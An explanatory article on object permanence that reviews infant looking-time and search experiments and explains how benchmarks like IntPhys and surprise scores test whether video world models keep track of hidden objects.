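# Testing whether video and world models keep track of hidden objects

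## What does it mean to keep track of something out of sight?

A ball rolls across a table and stops behind a small screen. Someone reaches in from the back, hidden by the screen, and takes the ball away. The screen then drops, and the table behind it is bare. An adult who watched from the front will be surprised. No ball was visible in the last few seconds, so the surprise must come from remembering that the ball went behind the screen and did not come out. Psychologists use the term object permanence for treating an object as still existing, somewhere definite, while one cannot sense it. Developmental psychologists have staged scenes like this for infants since the 1980s. Machine-learning researchers now show them to AI systems that learned from video, to test what the systems retain about an object once it is out of view.

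The adult in this scene is wrong, since the ball has gone, but expecting the ball was reasonable given the evidence. A viewer who expected a bare table would have matched the ending better, but could only have done so by dropping the ball from the scene once the screen covered it. A test of object permanence therefore has to look at what the viewer expected, because a viewer can guess the ending correctly after losing track of the ball.

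### World models, hidden states and beliefs

The AI systems in question are world models, a term people use loosely. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an early design by Schmidhuber, which paired a controller with a module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The paper says a world model should predict what follows from a particular action, run many steps ahead, and be useful for making decisions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes models that only watch video. Several of the models that researchers have tested on hidden objects don't take actions as input, so here a world model means a learned model that predicts how a scene will continue, with or without actions as input.

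Zhu describes incomplete sight with a standard framework, the partially observable Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in some state, s_t. The viewer receives only an observation, o_t, which depends on the state but may leave much of it out. The hidden state is whatever the current frame leaves out, such as whether the ball is behind the screen, exactly where it is, and how fast it was rolling. With the screen up, the frame looks the same whether the ball is there or not, so anything a viewer can work out about the ball has to come from earlier frames.

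Earlier frames seldom fully determine the hidden state either, so it is sensible to hold a probability for each possibility. A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden state s_t, written p(s_t | h_t), where h_t is the whole history of observations and actions. "Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply consciousness or conviction, so even a spreadsheet can hold a belief state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to choosing the best actions when the state is partly hidden.

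A trained network also contains long arrays of numbers that engineers often call its latent state. Zhu warns that, despite the name, this learned representation is not the state of the world. It may approximate the belief state, or it may encode something else that happens to help prediction. If a network turned every frame into the same constant, its next output would be perfectly predictable but would contain no information about the ball. Accurate prediction of a model's own representations is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept any particular information, and researchers have to test directly whether it has kept track of the ball.

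### Updating a belief about a hidden ball

Suppose the ball is certainly behind the screen at the start, and that at every step there is a probability of 0.05 that it leaves unseen and does not come back. Perhaps someone takes it, or it rolls out through a gap at the back. The chance that it survives one step is 0.95, and the chance that it survives ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Zhu calls this the prediction step, which updates the old belief using what one knows about how the world changes. The frames at steps one and ten are identical, both showing a screen on a table, but the correct belief has fallen from 0.95 to 0.60, so it cannot be computed from the current frame alone.

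Now the left half of the screen lifts and shows bare table. If the ball is still there, it was equally likely to be in either half, so the left half would be empty with probability 0.5. If the ball has gone, the left half is empty for certain. Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how well it predicted what the viewer has just seen:

(0.60 × 0.5) / (0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 1) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43.

This is the update step. The total probability that the ball remains falls from 0.60 to 0.43, while the probability that it is behind the right half rises from 0.30 to 0.43, because that is the only hiding place left. Updating the belief state produces both changes in one calculation, and a viewer looking for the ball would need both.

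By contrast, a model that only copies its last view keeps the ball at the spot where it vanished, with the same confidence after a thousand steps as after one. When the left half turns out to be empty, the model can replace the old view with the new one, but it has no rule for raising the probability that the ball is in the right half. This method still does very well in some tests. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, built such a model as a baseline for their study of video models. When the hidden object was stationary, the copied view favored "still there" in 97–98% of scenes. Success in tests where the ball stays in place and nobody removes it therefore doesn't by itself show whether a model has a belief about the ball or only a copy of its last view.

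The example also affects what should count as a failure. If a hidden object has a 0.05 chance of leaving at each step, the correct belief that it is still there drops below one half on the fourteenth step. A perfect reasoner forced to choose between "there" and "gone" will then answer "gone", even though it has tracked the object correctly. That answer is a mistake only where hidden objects rarely leave. In ordinary life this is mostly true of objects behind screens or in boxes over a second or two, and it is usually true of the test scenes. But a model learns its rates of disappearance from its training videos, where an object that goes out of view may well never come back.

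### Four abilities under one name

People use "object permanence" for several abilities that turn out to be separate when measured. The ability most easily mistaken for object permanence is tracking a visible object, which means recognising that the object in this frame is the same one as in the last. A system can do this very well with almost no memory, since each new frame shows the object again.

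Persistence in place, which means keeping a hidden object where it was last seen, requires a little more. If a coin is covered by a cup, the system must show the same coin in the same place when the cup lifts. The copier does this, and it is the correct way to treat any object at rest.

Remembering an object only as it was last seen doesn't work if the object moves or changes. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) describe a robot that turns away from a moving cart and must still know where the cart has gone. The robot needs the cart's position and velocity, and a way to predict how both will change while it isn't looking. One of the memories they test does this explicitly with a Kalman filter, a classical estimator that stores each object's position and velocity, along with the uncertainty in each, and advances these estimates at every step. The stored numbers describe a belief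 state in the shape of a bell curve. As with any memory for motion, a small error in velocity grows into a large error in position if the object goes unobserved for long.

Hidden objects can change in ways other than position. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, give the example of water pouring into a cup, which keeps filling whether or not anyone is watching. A process that continues unobserved is usually called state evolution. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, ask for a video in which a cat jumps onto a bed while the camera turns away and comes back. The cat should then be on the bed, but a system that only preserves hidden objects as they were will show it still on the floor, even though each frame may look perfectly natural.

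Containers need a different kind of inference. If someone puts the ball in a box and slides the box across the table, the ball's last visible position and velocity no longer show where it is, but the box is in plain view and the ball is inside it. *Learning Object Permanence from Video* (Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues, 2020) argues for treating this as a separate problem. When an object is behind a screen, a system should keep attending to the object and infer its path from past data, but when an object is inside something, the system should switch its attention to the container. The paper gives the example of a person who gets into a taxi that then drives off. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder version in which two marked boxes close over two different objects, swap places and open again. A system that remembers only which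 object was on the left will put it in the wrong box.

Shamsian and colleagues provided early measurements of how performance differs across these abilities. They labelled every frame of their synthetic videos according to whether the target was visible, behind something, inside a stationary container or carried in a moving one. They scored each system by how much its predicted box around the target overlapped the true one, with 100 for a perfect match. One baseline followed the target with a standard tracker and, on losing it, switched to whatever object was at the last known location. It scored 90 on visible targets, 54 on targets behind something, 40 on contained ones and 34 on carried ones. A hand-written rule that switched to the nearest object instead scored higher on contained targets (55) and carried ones (56) but lower on targets behind something (47), which is consistent with the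 two situations requiring different reasoning. The tracker averaged 71 over all frames, but this barely reflected its poor performance on carried targets, because they made up only about 4% of the test frames, while visible targets made up 64%.

### What each kind of model puts out

Researchers have to judge whether a video model keeps track of a hidden ball from whatever the model produces, because they can't ask it where the ball is and expect the kind of answer a person would give. These outputs differ considerably across four kinds of model.

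Some models, of which Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best known in this field, predict learned features. One part, the encoder, turns small patches of video into features, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network worked out during training. Another part, the predictor, estimates the features of patches hidden from the encoder. Its output is also numbers, so it can't be checked by eye. Xie and Alanwar instead make two versions of a video that differ only in the hidden region, one with the ball and one without. They run both through the encoder and check which set of features is closer to the prediction. How to read the result depends on the training objective. V-JEPA 2 learns by minimising absolute error, and when only two outcomes are possible, the best single guess under that rule is the more likely one. At a belief of 0.60 that the ball is there, an ideal predictor of this sort would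 give the features of a ball, and at 0.43 it would give those of a bare table. Its output would not show that the odds were close.

Other models, such as VideoMAE, reconstruct the pixels in missing patches of a video. A researcher can look at the output or, as Xie and Alanwar do, compare it numerically with each of the two true versions. Uncertainty can make the output blurred or faint, because a model that minimises squared error does best by averaging the possibilities. At a belief of 0.60, the ideal reconstruction is a faint ball, blended from 60% ball and 40% background. Such output can therefore come from a model that has kept the object with some uncertainty, or from one that has kept very little. Blur is also one of the drawbacks that feature prediction avoids, as Zidan and colleagues note.

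Models that predict the next token treat video much as a language model treats text. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1 is the main example. A separate program, the tokenizer, compresses the video into a sequence of codes from a fixed vocabulary, and the model then gives a probability for every code that might come next. These probabilities are the closest output to an explicit belief, because a researcher can supply one ending with the ball and one without it and check which the model assigns the higher probability. The codes are coarse, however, with one chunk covering 1.07 seconds in Xie and Alanwar's set-up. Also, once the model has received the first chunk that contains the ball, the ball is part of the model's input, so later success is not evidence of memory. Xie and Alanwar therefore score only that first chunk.

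Diffusion video generators, such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, produce whole clips. They start with random noise and remove it over many small steps until a video remains, guided by a text prompt, a starting image, the opening of a clip or a camera path. Each output is only one of many continuations the model could have produced, so the usual test is to check what the model shows when the hidden area comes back into view. Zhang and colleagues supply 60 frames and have human raters judge the 60 that the model adds. Ma and colleagues ask the model to cover the scene with a curtain or a sheet of cardboard and then uncover it, or to turn the camera away and back.

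A single clip is weak evidence of what a model believes. If the ball is still on the table with probability 0.60, a perfect generator should show it in about six clips out of ten and an empty table in the rest, and neither outcome is an error. The generator also has to produce a video in which the object is hidden, which it may fail to do. Lu and colleagues describe videos in which the cat moves with the camera and never leaves the view. Because the cat is never hidden, these clips should not count for or against the model's memory.

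All four kinds of model learn from video, and in most video each frame is an excellent guide to the next. A screen that stood on the table a moment ago still stands there now. While the screen hides a ball, a model that stores the ball's location and a model that stores nothing about the ball can produce exactly the same frames. *WorldFoundry* (2026), a paper on infrastructure for these systems, places the two at different levels of capability. A model at the lowest level interprets or synthesises observations without any persistent state, while a model above that level infers a state and maintains it from one observation to the next. To tell whether a model carries a state for the ball or only continues the picture, a tester has to remove the screen or find a way to examine the model's internals.

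## How did researchers test infants, and what do the results show?

Infants cannot report where they think a hidden ball is, so psychologists have to infer it from behaviour. They have mainly measured whether an infant reaches for a hidden object and how long an infant looks at what happens next. Reaching tests suggest that infants acquire object permanence at about nine months, while looking tests suggest four months or earlier. Much of the argument in this field is over which age is correct, and that depends on how to interpret a long look.

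### Searching for a hidden toy

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget tested infants by hiding things from them. When he covered an attractive toy with a cloth, infants younger than about nine months did not lift the cloth, although they could lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that a young infant treats a vanished object as "a mere image which reenters the void" (recounted in Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985, *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*).

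Infants who have begun to search for hidden objects make a mistake known as the A-not-B error. The experimenter hides a toy under box A several times, and the infant finds it each time. Then, as the infant watches, the experimenter hides the toy under box B, which is just as easy to reach. Infants typically search under A again at ten months or younger, but under B by twelve months. Piaget took the error to mean that the infant still tied the object to the action that had recovered it before.

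Later work made the error harder to interpret. Adele Diamond found in 1985 that it depends on the delay between hiding and reaching. A delay of under two seconds caused the error at seven and a half months, but by twelve months it took a delay of more than ten seconds. Linda Smith and Esther Thelen got ten-month-olds to search correctly by standing them up for the B trial. An infant's reach evidently depends on memory, habit and posture, as well as on where the infant thinks the toy is.

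Piaget also saw younger infants do things that look like object permanence. From about four months, an infant who loses sight of a moving object looks for it further along its path. Piaget thought the infant was only continuing an action already under way. The same explanation fits an experiment by T. G. R. Bower and Jennifer Wishart, in which five-month-olds reached for an object after the lights went out, since they might have started reaching while they could still see. Baillargeon and colleagues therefore wanted a test that involved no searching and that an infant could not pass by continuing an earlier action.

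### The rotating screen

To test whether infants keep track of hidden objects, researchers used a second physical rule, that one solid object cannot move through the space another occupies. If an infant is surprised when a visible object passes through the place where a hidden one stands, the infant must have taken the hidden one into account. In this kind of design, which psychologists call violation of expectation, the experimenter shows a possible and an impossible event and compares how long infants look at each.

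Twenty-one five-month-olds each sat on a parent's lap facing a small stage. A wooden screen lay flat on the stage floor, hinged so that it could swing up and over like a drawbridge. The experiment began with habituation, which means repeating an event until the infant loses interest. The screen swung through a full 180 degrees and back, with nothing behind it. Each trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, and the trials continued until looking time over three trials in a row had fallen to half its starting level or less. Infants took about seven trials on average to reach this point.

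The experimenters then put a yellow box behind the screen, where the infant could see it, and alternated two events. In the possible event, the screen rose and hid the box, stopped at 120 degrees, where it would touch the box, and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees, then swung back to show the box standing where it had been. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror, switching the lights so that the infant saw a second, identical stage with no box. The observers who timed the infants' looking could not see the stage and did not know the order of events, and the parents wore glasses that blocked their view.

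The infants looked longer at the impossible event, a difference that would arise by chance about four times in 10,000 if they had no preference (F(1, 83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004). Baillargeon and colleagues also tested 22 other infants in a control where the box stood out of the screen's path, so both movements were possible. These infants showed no overall preference (p = 0.42), although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials.

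In this experiment, as in many later ones, the impossible event was visually the more familiar one. The infants had already watched the screen swing through 180 degrees until they were bored with it, while the shorter swing was new. An infant who forgot the box as soon as the screen covered it, and who preferred new sights, should therefore have looked longer at the possible event. This means that a preference for the new screen movement cannot explain the predicted result, which was longer looking at the impossible event.

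To pass this test, an infant must remember the box and expect solid objects to block each other. An infant who remembered the box but lacked that expectation would fail, so a failure would not show that the infant had forgotten the box. Because the box never moves, the infant only needs to expect it to stay where it was.

### Younger infants, and the times in seconds

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the test on younger infants with several improvements. In the 1985 version, the screen hid the box for 10 seconds of a 12-second cycle in the impossible event and for 6 seconds of an 8-second cycle in the possible one. Baillargeon added a short pause that made these proportions almost equal. The control infants saw no box during the test, because a box to one side might have drawn their eyes away from the screen.

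| Infants | What stood behind the screen | Full swing (seconds) | Shorter swing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months | box | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months | nothing | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ months, fast habituators | box | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ months, slow habituators | box | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, fast habituators | nothing | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| 3½ months, slow habituators | nothing | 20.3 | 18.3 |
| 3½ months, second group, fast | toy | 22.0 | 14.2 |
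| 3½ months, second group, slow | toy | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The result is clear at four and a half months, though each condition had twelve infants. The three-and-a-half-month-olds showed no overall effect. Baillargeon then noticed that those who had lost interest within six or seven habituation trials behaved like the older infants, while the rest did not. Splitting a sample after seeing the data is risky because some split will usually produce an effect by chance. Baillargeon therefore tested another 24 infants, using a Mr. Potato Head toy instead of the box, and found the same pattern when she split them the same way. This makes the split much more credible, but the evidence for permanence at three and a half months still comes from about half of the infants tested.

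### Cars, walls and dolls

In the rotating-screen test, the possible and impossible events look different because the screen moves further in one of them. Baillargeon's 1986 experiment with six- and eight-month-olds avoided this difference. Infants first saw a box standing either on a toy car's track or just behind it. A screen then hid the box, and the car rolled down a ramp, went behind the screen and came out on the other side. The two events looked the same once the screen was in place, so infants could recognize the impossible one only by remembering where the box stood. They looked longer when the box had been on the track, where it should have blocked the car.

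Elizabeth Spelke's group hid the moving object instead. *Origins of knowledge* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which a ball rolled behind a screen towards a wall. The screen then lifted to show the ball either resting against the near side of the wall or lying beyond it. According to Perez and Feigenson (2022), infants looked significantly longer when the ball had apparently gone through the wall. Here too the impossible outcome was the familiar one, because the ball had always ended up at the far end during habituation, before the experimenters added the wall. Across the 1992 experiments, infants' looking was consistent with continuity and solidity but not with gravity or inertia, so an infant may expect a hidden ball to stay on an unbroken path without expecting it to keep its speed and direction.

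The solidity result does not always replicate. Bremner and colleagues used eye tracking with 47 four-month-olds and a very similar arrangement of ball, screen and wall. The infants did not look longer when the ball turned up beyond the wall, and the researchers concluded that infants this age have a limited ability to represent the possible path of a moving object.

Spelke's group also tested continuity without a collision in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy* (Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues, 1995). Four-month-olds watched an object pass behind two narrow screens with a gap between them. Some infants saw the object cross the gap. Others saw nothing in the gap before an object emerged from behind the second screen, which is possible only if there are two objects. The experimenters then showed either one or two objects in plain view. How long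 infants looked at each display depended on which motion they had seen, which suggests that they had used the empty gap to work out how many objects there were.

Karen Wynn's 1992 hidden-addition study was more demanding because the hidden contents changed. *Babies and Math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017) describes the procedure. Five-month-olds saw a Mickey Mouse doll on a stage. A screen came up to hide it, and the infants saw a hand carry a second doll behind the screen. The screen then dropped to show either two dolls or, after a secret removal, one. Another group began with two dolls and saw a hand take one away. Infants looked longer at one doll after the addition and at two after the subtraction. A viewer who remembered only the stage as it looked before the screen came up would expect the wrong number in both cases.

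Wynn's evidence was statistically weak. Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019), a critique of the study, gives the main results as t(30) = 2.078, p = 0.046, for the first experiment and t(14) = 1.795, p = 0.047, for the second. The second p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, like the one used for the first experiment, would roughly double it. Moore and Cocas (2006) reproduced the effect when they analysed their data as Wynn had, but a fuller analysis showed that boys and girls behaved differently and that the boys did not fit Wynn's prediction.

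Christodoulou and colleagues pooled 12 studies with 550 infants and found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations in the direction Wynn reported. They judged that some studies with null results had probably gone unpublished, but that the effect would remain positive after allowing for this publication bias. The effect is therefore probably real and fairly small, but it may not involve arithmetic. In one experiment they review, Claudia Uller and colleagues found the effect only when the first doll was on the stage before the screen went up. That result fits better with infants keeping a mental file on each doll than with infants adding numbers. Keeping such files would be enough for object permanence.

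### What does a long look measure?

Marshall Haith argued in 1998 that developmental psychologists inferred too much from looking times. A difference in looking time shows that infants can tell two events apart, but Haith thought researchers should rule out perceptual explanations for the difference before concluding that infants were reasoning. Around the same time, several groups returned to the rotating-screen experiment to look for such explanations.

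One possible explanation is that infants like more movement. Susan Rivera and colleagues reported in 1999 that infants looked longer at the full swing even when nothing about it was impossible. Familiarity may also explain the result. Infants usually prefer a change after seeing something many times, but they often prefer to see it again while they are still taking it in. If the habituation phase ended too early, the full swing's familiarity, which was meant to protect the experiment, would have drawn infants' attention and produced the result.

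Some simple algebra shows how to separate the explanations. Let I be the extra seconds infants look at an event because it is impossible, and N the extra seconds they look at a movement because it is new to them. N is negative if they prefer what they know. After habituation to the full swing, the impossible event is the familiar one, so

looking at impossible − looking at possible = I − N.

If N is positive, a positive result means that I is positive too. If N is negative, infants can look longer at the impossible event even though I is zero. Now habituate a second group to the shorter swing. The impossible event is then the new one, and the difference becomes I + N. The average of the two differences is I, whatever the sign of N. (A general liking for larger movements would also have to come off, and a control without a box can measure that.)

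In work published in 1997 and 2000, Richard Bogartz and colleagues argued for designs of this kind, in which different infants habituate to different events. They used one to test infants of five and a half months with the rotating screen. Familiarity and novelty accounted for how long the infants looked, and the researchers detected no additional effect of impossibility. Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen reported a similar result in 2000 with eight-month-olds. Infants who had fully habituated preferred what was new, infants who had not fully habituated preferred what was familiar, and neither group seemed to respond to the impossibility.

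These results are serious, but the original data do not fit the familiarity account very well. In Baillargeon's no-box control, the full swing was just as familiar as in the main experiment, yet infants looked at it for 1.1 seconds less than at the shorter one. With the box there, they looked at the full swing for 11.5 seconds longer. To explain this difference, a critic has to assume that a new box makes the scene harder to take in and so pushes infants back towards the movement they know. The 1985 control counts against this, because it included a new box beside the screen and still found no overall preference, although infants may have been looking at the box. If the familiarity account were right, the infants who habituated slowly should also have been the ones still attracted to the familiar full swing, but in both groups they looked slightly longer at the shorter one.

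There was a similar dispute over Wynn's dolls. The wrong answer is also the number of dolls that the infant saw just before the screen went up, so Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks proposed in 2002 that infants were looking at what they recognised. Carey (2002) replied in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants* that their data were a strong challenge to Wynn and equally relevant to the mental-file explanation. Later studies varied infants' exposure to one or two dolls beforehand. Christodoulou and colleagues conclude from these studies that familiarity alone does not seem to explain the effect, though it did change the results in some conditions.

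Defenders of the method have also tested infants without habituating them first. Su-hua Wang, Renée Baillargeon and Laura Brueckner reported in 2004 that four-month-olds given no earlier trials still looked longer when a wide object disappeared into a container too narrow for it. The experiment therefore had not made either event more familiar. Differences in how the two events look could still affect looking times, so this reply depends on matching their appearance carefully.

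Another defence relies on what infants do after the surprise. In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson found that eleven-month-olds who saw a ball appear to pass through a wall tended to bang the ball, while those who saw a toy appear to float tended to drop it. Perez and Feigenson found that infants no longer explored such an object more than usual once they had seen an explanation for the event. A preference for familiar pictures would not explain why infants test the property that seemed to fail. However, these infants were much older than Baillargeon's and old enough to search for hidden toys.

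Researchers still disagree about the violation-of-expectation method. Paulus (2022) treats a method as a hypothesis that evidence can count against, and argues that researchers should give this one up. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it, citing thousands of studies and evidence that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon review the common criticisms and replies in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm* (2024), and note that researchers now combine looking times with brain measures and other behaviour. They write from within this research tradition and openly aim to counter scepticism that rejects the findings in advance.

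The broadest evidence comes from *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered meta-analysis of 76 published and unpublished studies. Infants looked longer at things that were perceptually new and at things that were conceptually surprising, and each effect held independently of the other. Perceptual novelty therefore affects looking times, as the critics argue, but the defenders are right that it does not account for all of them. An average over many studies cannot explain the result of a particular one, so the rotating-screen experiment remains contested even if the method works in general.

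### Looking without reaching

If four-month-olds know that the box is still there, it is odd that they do not lift a cloth to get a toy until months later. Baillargeon and colleagues thought poor memory was an unlikely explanation, since infants in their experiment had to remember the box for at least three seconds and few search tasks require much longer. They preferred the explanation that young infants cannot yet do one thing to make another possible, such as lifting a cloth to grasp a toy. Infants begin to combine actions like this at about eight or nine months. Baillargeon noted a problem with this explanation in 1987. Piaget had observed infants of three and four months pulling a chain to shake a toy attached to the other end, so they can already use one object to affect another.

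Yuko Munakata and colleagues tested the action explanation in 1997. They taught seven-month-olds to retrieve a toy, for example by pulling the towel it stood on, and then put a screen in front of the toy. The infants retrieved it more often when the screen was transparent than when it was opaque. Both cases required the same actions, so difficulty with the actions cannot explain the difference.

Munakata proposes that an infant's representation of a hidden object comes in degrees. It weakens when the object goes out of sight and grows stronger with age and experience. A weak representation may be enough to make an infant look longer at a strange event but not enough to guide a reach. Munakata and colleagues built a small neural network that showed this pattern. As it learned to predict when objects would reappear, its internal signal for a hidden object became strong enough to drive the output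 representing looking before it could drive the output representing reaching. On this view, whether a six-month-old knows the toy is there depends on what the infant has to do with the knowledge. The account would also explain why infants reach for a toy in the dark, where no visible cloth competes with a weak memory of it.

The gap between looking and acting lasts well beyond infancy. In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000) turned some of the infant looking tasks into search tasks and gave them to 153 two-year-olds. A ball fell behind a screen that also hid a shelf in its path, and the children failed to look for it on the shelf. Two-year-olds can reach into a box, so clumsiness doesn't explain the failure. It may be partly because children in a search test have to work out the result in advance and choose a place to look, while infants in a looking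 test only have to notice that something is wrong with the result when the screen lifts. Spelke (2001) wrote that, despite intensive study, researchers had no definitive answer to how babies represent an object that moves out of view.

### What machine tests can borrow

Researchers who test video models can match events far more exactly than infant researchers could on a physical stage. The mirror in the 1985 experiment made the lights flicker, and in 1987 an experimenter had to move a platform in every condition so that its noise would not distinguish them. Two computer-made videos can be identical in every pixel from the moment the object is hidden, as Baillargeon's two car events nearly were. Researchers can also add the control that critics wanted, in which the same ending follows a history that makes it possible. If the model's surprise score is high for the ending in both cases, something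 other than the hidden object is raising the score.

Familiarity is harder to remove. A model with fixed weights does not habituate over seven trials, but some endings will be common and others rare in the very large set of videos it was trained on. The difference between noticing and acting also applies to models. A model's representation of a hidden ball could be strong enough to raise the surprise score when the ball is missing, but too weak or too hard to read out for a robot's planner to use in fetching it.

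## How is the infant test turned into a test of a model?

In 2018, two research groups turned infant experiments into videos for neural networks. In *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind animated five of the experiments and trained a network on similar scenes that obeyed physics. In *IntPhys 2019*, Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) introduced IntPhys, a public benchmark for any system that can give a video a plausibility score. Both groups replaced infants' looking time with a number computed from the model's output.

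### From a drawbridge to a falling plank

Piloto and colleagues based their test of object permanence on the rotating-screen experiment with infants. A plank tips over onto an object and hides it. In the possible video, the plank comes to rest leaning on the object. In the impossible one, the object disappears while the plank covers it, so the plank ends up flat on the floor even though no frame shows the object disappearing.

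A network might find the flat plank surprising only because planks seldom ended up flat in its training videos. Piloto and colleagues therefore added training videos in which the plank falls flat on an empty floor or beside an object. They also tested a reversed pair of videos that both begin with an empty floor. The plank ends up flat in the possible video, while in the impossible one it is propped up by an object that has appeared underneath.

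Piloto and colleagues' network has a memory and describes each frame with a probability distribution over a compressed set of variables. It computes one distribution before receiving the frame and another afterwards. The surprise score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how much the frame changed the network's estimate. They chose this measure because earlier research had found that it predicts how long people look at something.

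Networks trained on one principle at a time had higher average surprise for the impossible videos on all five principles. A single network trained on all five did too, except on containment, where the impossible video shows a box moving away while the cube inside it stays behind. But these are averages over 8,000 pairs, enough to make even a very small difference statistically significant, and the results varied considerably from pair to pair. Later studies usually report the share of pairs in which a model's surprise is higher for the impossible video.

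### The four videos of an IntPhys set

Each video in an IntPhys set for object permanence begins with one or two objects on a stage. A screen rises to hide them and then comes down to show one or two objects. Combining the two beginnings with the two endings gives four videos.

| Before the screen rises | One object afterwards | Two objects afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One object | possible | impossible |
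| Two objects | impossible | possible |

Together, the two possible videos contain the same frames as the two impossible ones, pixel for pixel. Suppose a system has no memory, and its error is 1 whenever the ending shows one object and 3 whenever it shows two. When the videos start with one object, it correctly gives the impossible video the higher error. When they start with two, it wrongly gives the possible video the higher error. It therefore gets half the pairs right, the same as guessing. Bogartz and colleagues sought the same cancellation by habituating different infants to different events.

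IntPhys also tests whether objects keep their shape and whether they move along continuous paths. For each principle, the change happens either in plain view or behind a screen, with one to three objects that stay still or move. The hardest condition has two violations that undo each other. For example, an object might appear behind one screen and disappear behind the next, so comparing the beginning of the video with the end doesn't reveal either violation.

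The visible condition helps to explain failures in the hidden one. Riochet and colleagues trained a network to predict which parts of a later frame would be object, screen or background. When it predicted 35 frames (about 2.3 seconds) ahead, it got 7% of the permanence sets wrong if the change was visible and 52% wrong if it was hidden. The network could evidently detect a change in the number of objects, so its errors in the hidden condition probably came from problems with memory or long-range prediction.

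Researchers still use visible violations as tests in their own right. *LeWorldModel* (2026) compares a world model's surprise when an object suddenly changes colour with its surprise when the object jumps to a random place. The colour change is a useful comparison because any abrupt change might raise prediction error. But if the object is in view when it jumps, a model can detect the jump from neighbouring frames without remembering anything hidden.

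### Three ways to compute surprise

Most surprise scores compare a prediction with what the video then shows. A model that predicts pixels can use the squared difference between predicted and actual pixels, added up over the frame:

S = Σ (predicted pixel − actual pixel)².

For a model that predicts features, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, use

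S = ‖ p(f(past frames)) − g(future frames) ‖₁,

where f is the encoder for the past, p is the predictor, g is the encoder that produces the target, and the bars mean adding up the absolute differences. A model that outputs probabilities allows a third score, the negative log-likelihood:

S = −log P(future frames | past frames).

These scores treat uncertainty differently. Suppose an ideal predictor has to predict a single number, which is 1 if the ball is behind the screen and 0 if it is not. The table gives the predictor's surprise when the screen drops, first if the ball is there and then if it is not.

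| Belief that the ball is there | Squared error | Absolute error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.00 / 0.90 | 0 / 1 | 0.05 / 3.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 / 0.36 | 0 / 1 | 0.51 / 0.92 |
| 0.43 | 0.32 / 0.18 | 1 / 0 | 0.84 / 0.56 |

All three scores are higher for the ending to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The absolute error is the only one that is the same whether the likelier ending has a probability of 0.95 or 0.60, so a large gap in that score does not imply a confident prediction. Xie and Alanwar also trained some of their predictors to estimate their own typical error, b. For these predictors, the score becomes |error|/b + log 2b, so a given error adds less surprise when b is larger.

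### Judging pairs and judging single videos

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the impossible video has the higher surprise score. Guessing gives 50% on average, but with 60 pairs a guesser will score between about 37% and 63% in 95% of tests. Riochet and colleagues instead score sets of two possible and two impossible videos, and count an error when the possible videos have the lower total plausibility. Read literally, their formula counts a tie as correct, so a system that gave every video the same score would make no errors. Counting ties as half right fixes this.

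It is harder to judge a video without its partner, because a possible video of a complicated scene can have a higher prediction error than an impossible video of a simple one. Riochet and colleagues measure how well a model judges single videos with the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen possible video has a higher plausibility score than a randomly chosen impossible one. The network that got 7% of sets wrong when the change was visible had an error of 37% on this measure.

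Garrido and colleagues report surprise scores for V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. On the permanence videos, the average score was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. The difference within a pair averaged only 0.008, while scores among videos of the same kind had a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016. Variation between scenes can therefore hide the difference when a video is judged alone, but comparing the two videos of a pair removes most of that variation.

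Human scores usually come from ratings of single videos. Riochet and colleagues collected ratings this way, and people's error rates on object permanence were 18% for visible changes and 30% for hidden ones. *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories* (Dasgupta, Duan and colleagues, 2021) showed each person only the expected or the surprising version of a scene, so nobody could compare the two. Comparing a model's pairwise accuracy with human scores from such studies therefore overstates how well the model does relative to people.

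### One score for a whole video

A model produces a surprise score at many points in a video, and the tester has to combine them. Suppose the screen drops after the second of four points, and the model's errors are

possible video: 1, 1, 1, 3
impossible video: 1, 1, 2.5, 2.5.

The mean error is 1.5 for the possible video and 1.75 for the impossible one, so the model gets the pair right because the impossible video scores higher. If the maximum error is used instead, the scores are 3 and 2.5, and the model gets the same pair wrong. The error of 3 might come from something possible but hard to predict, such as a new object entering the scene.

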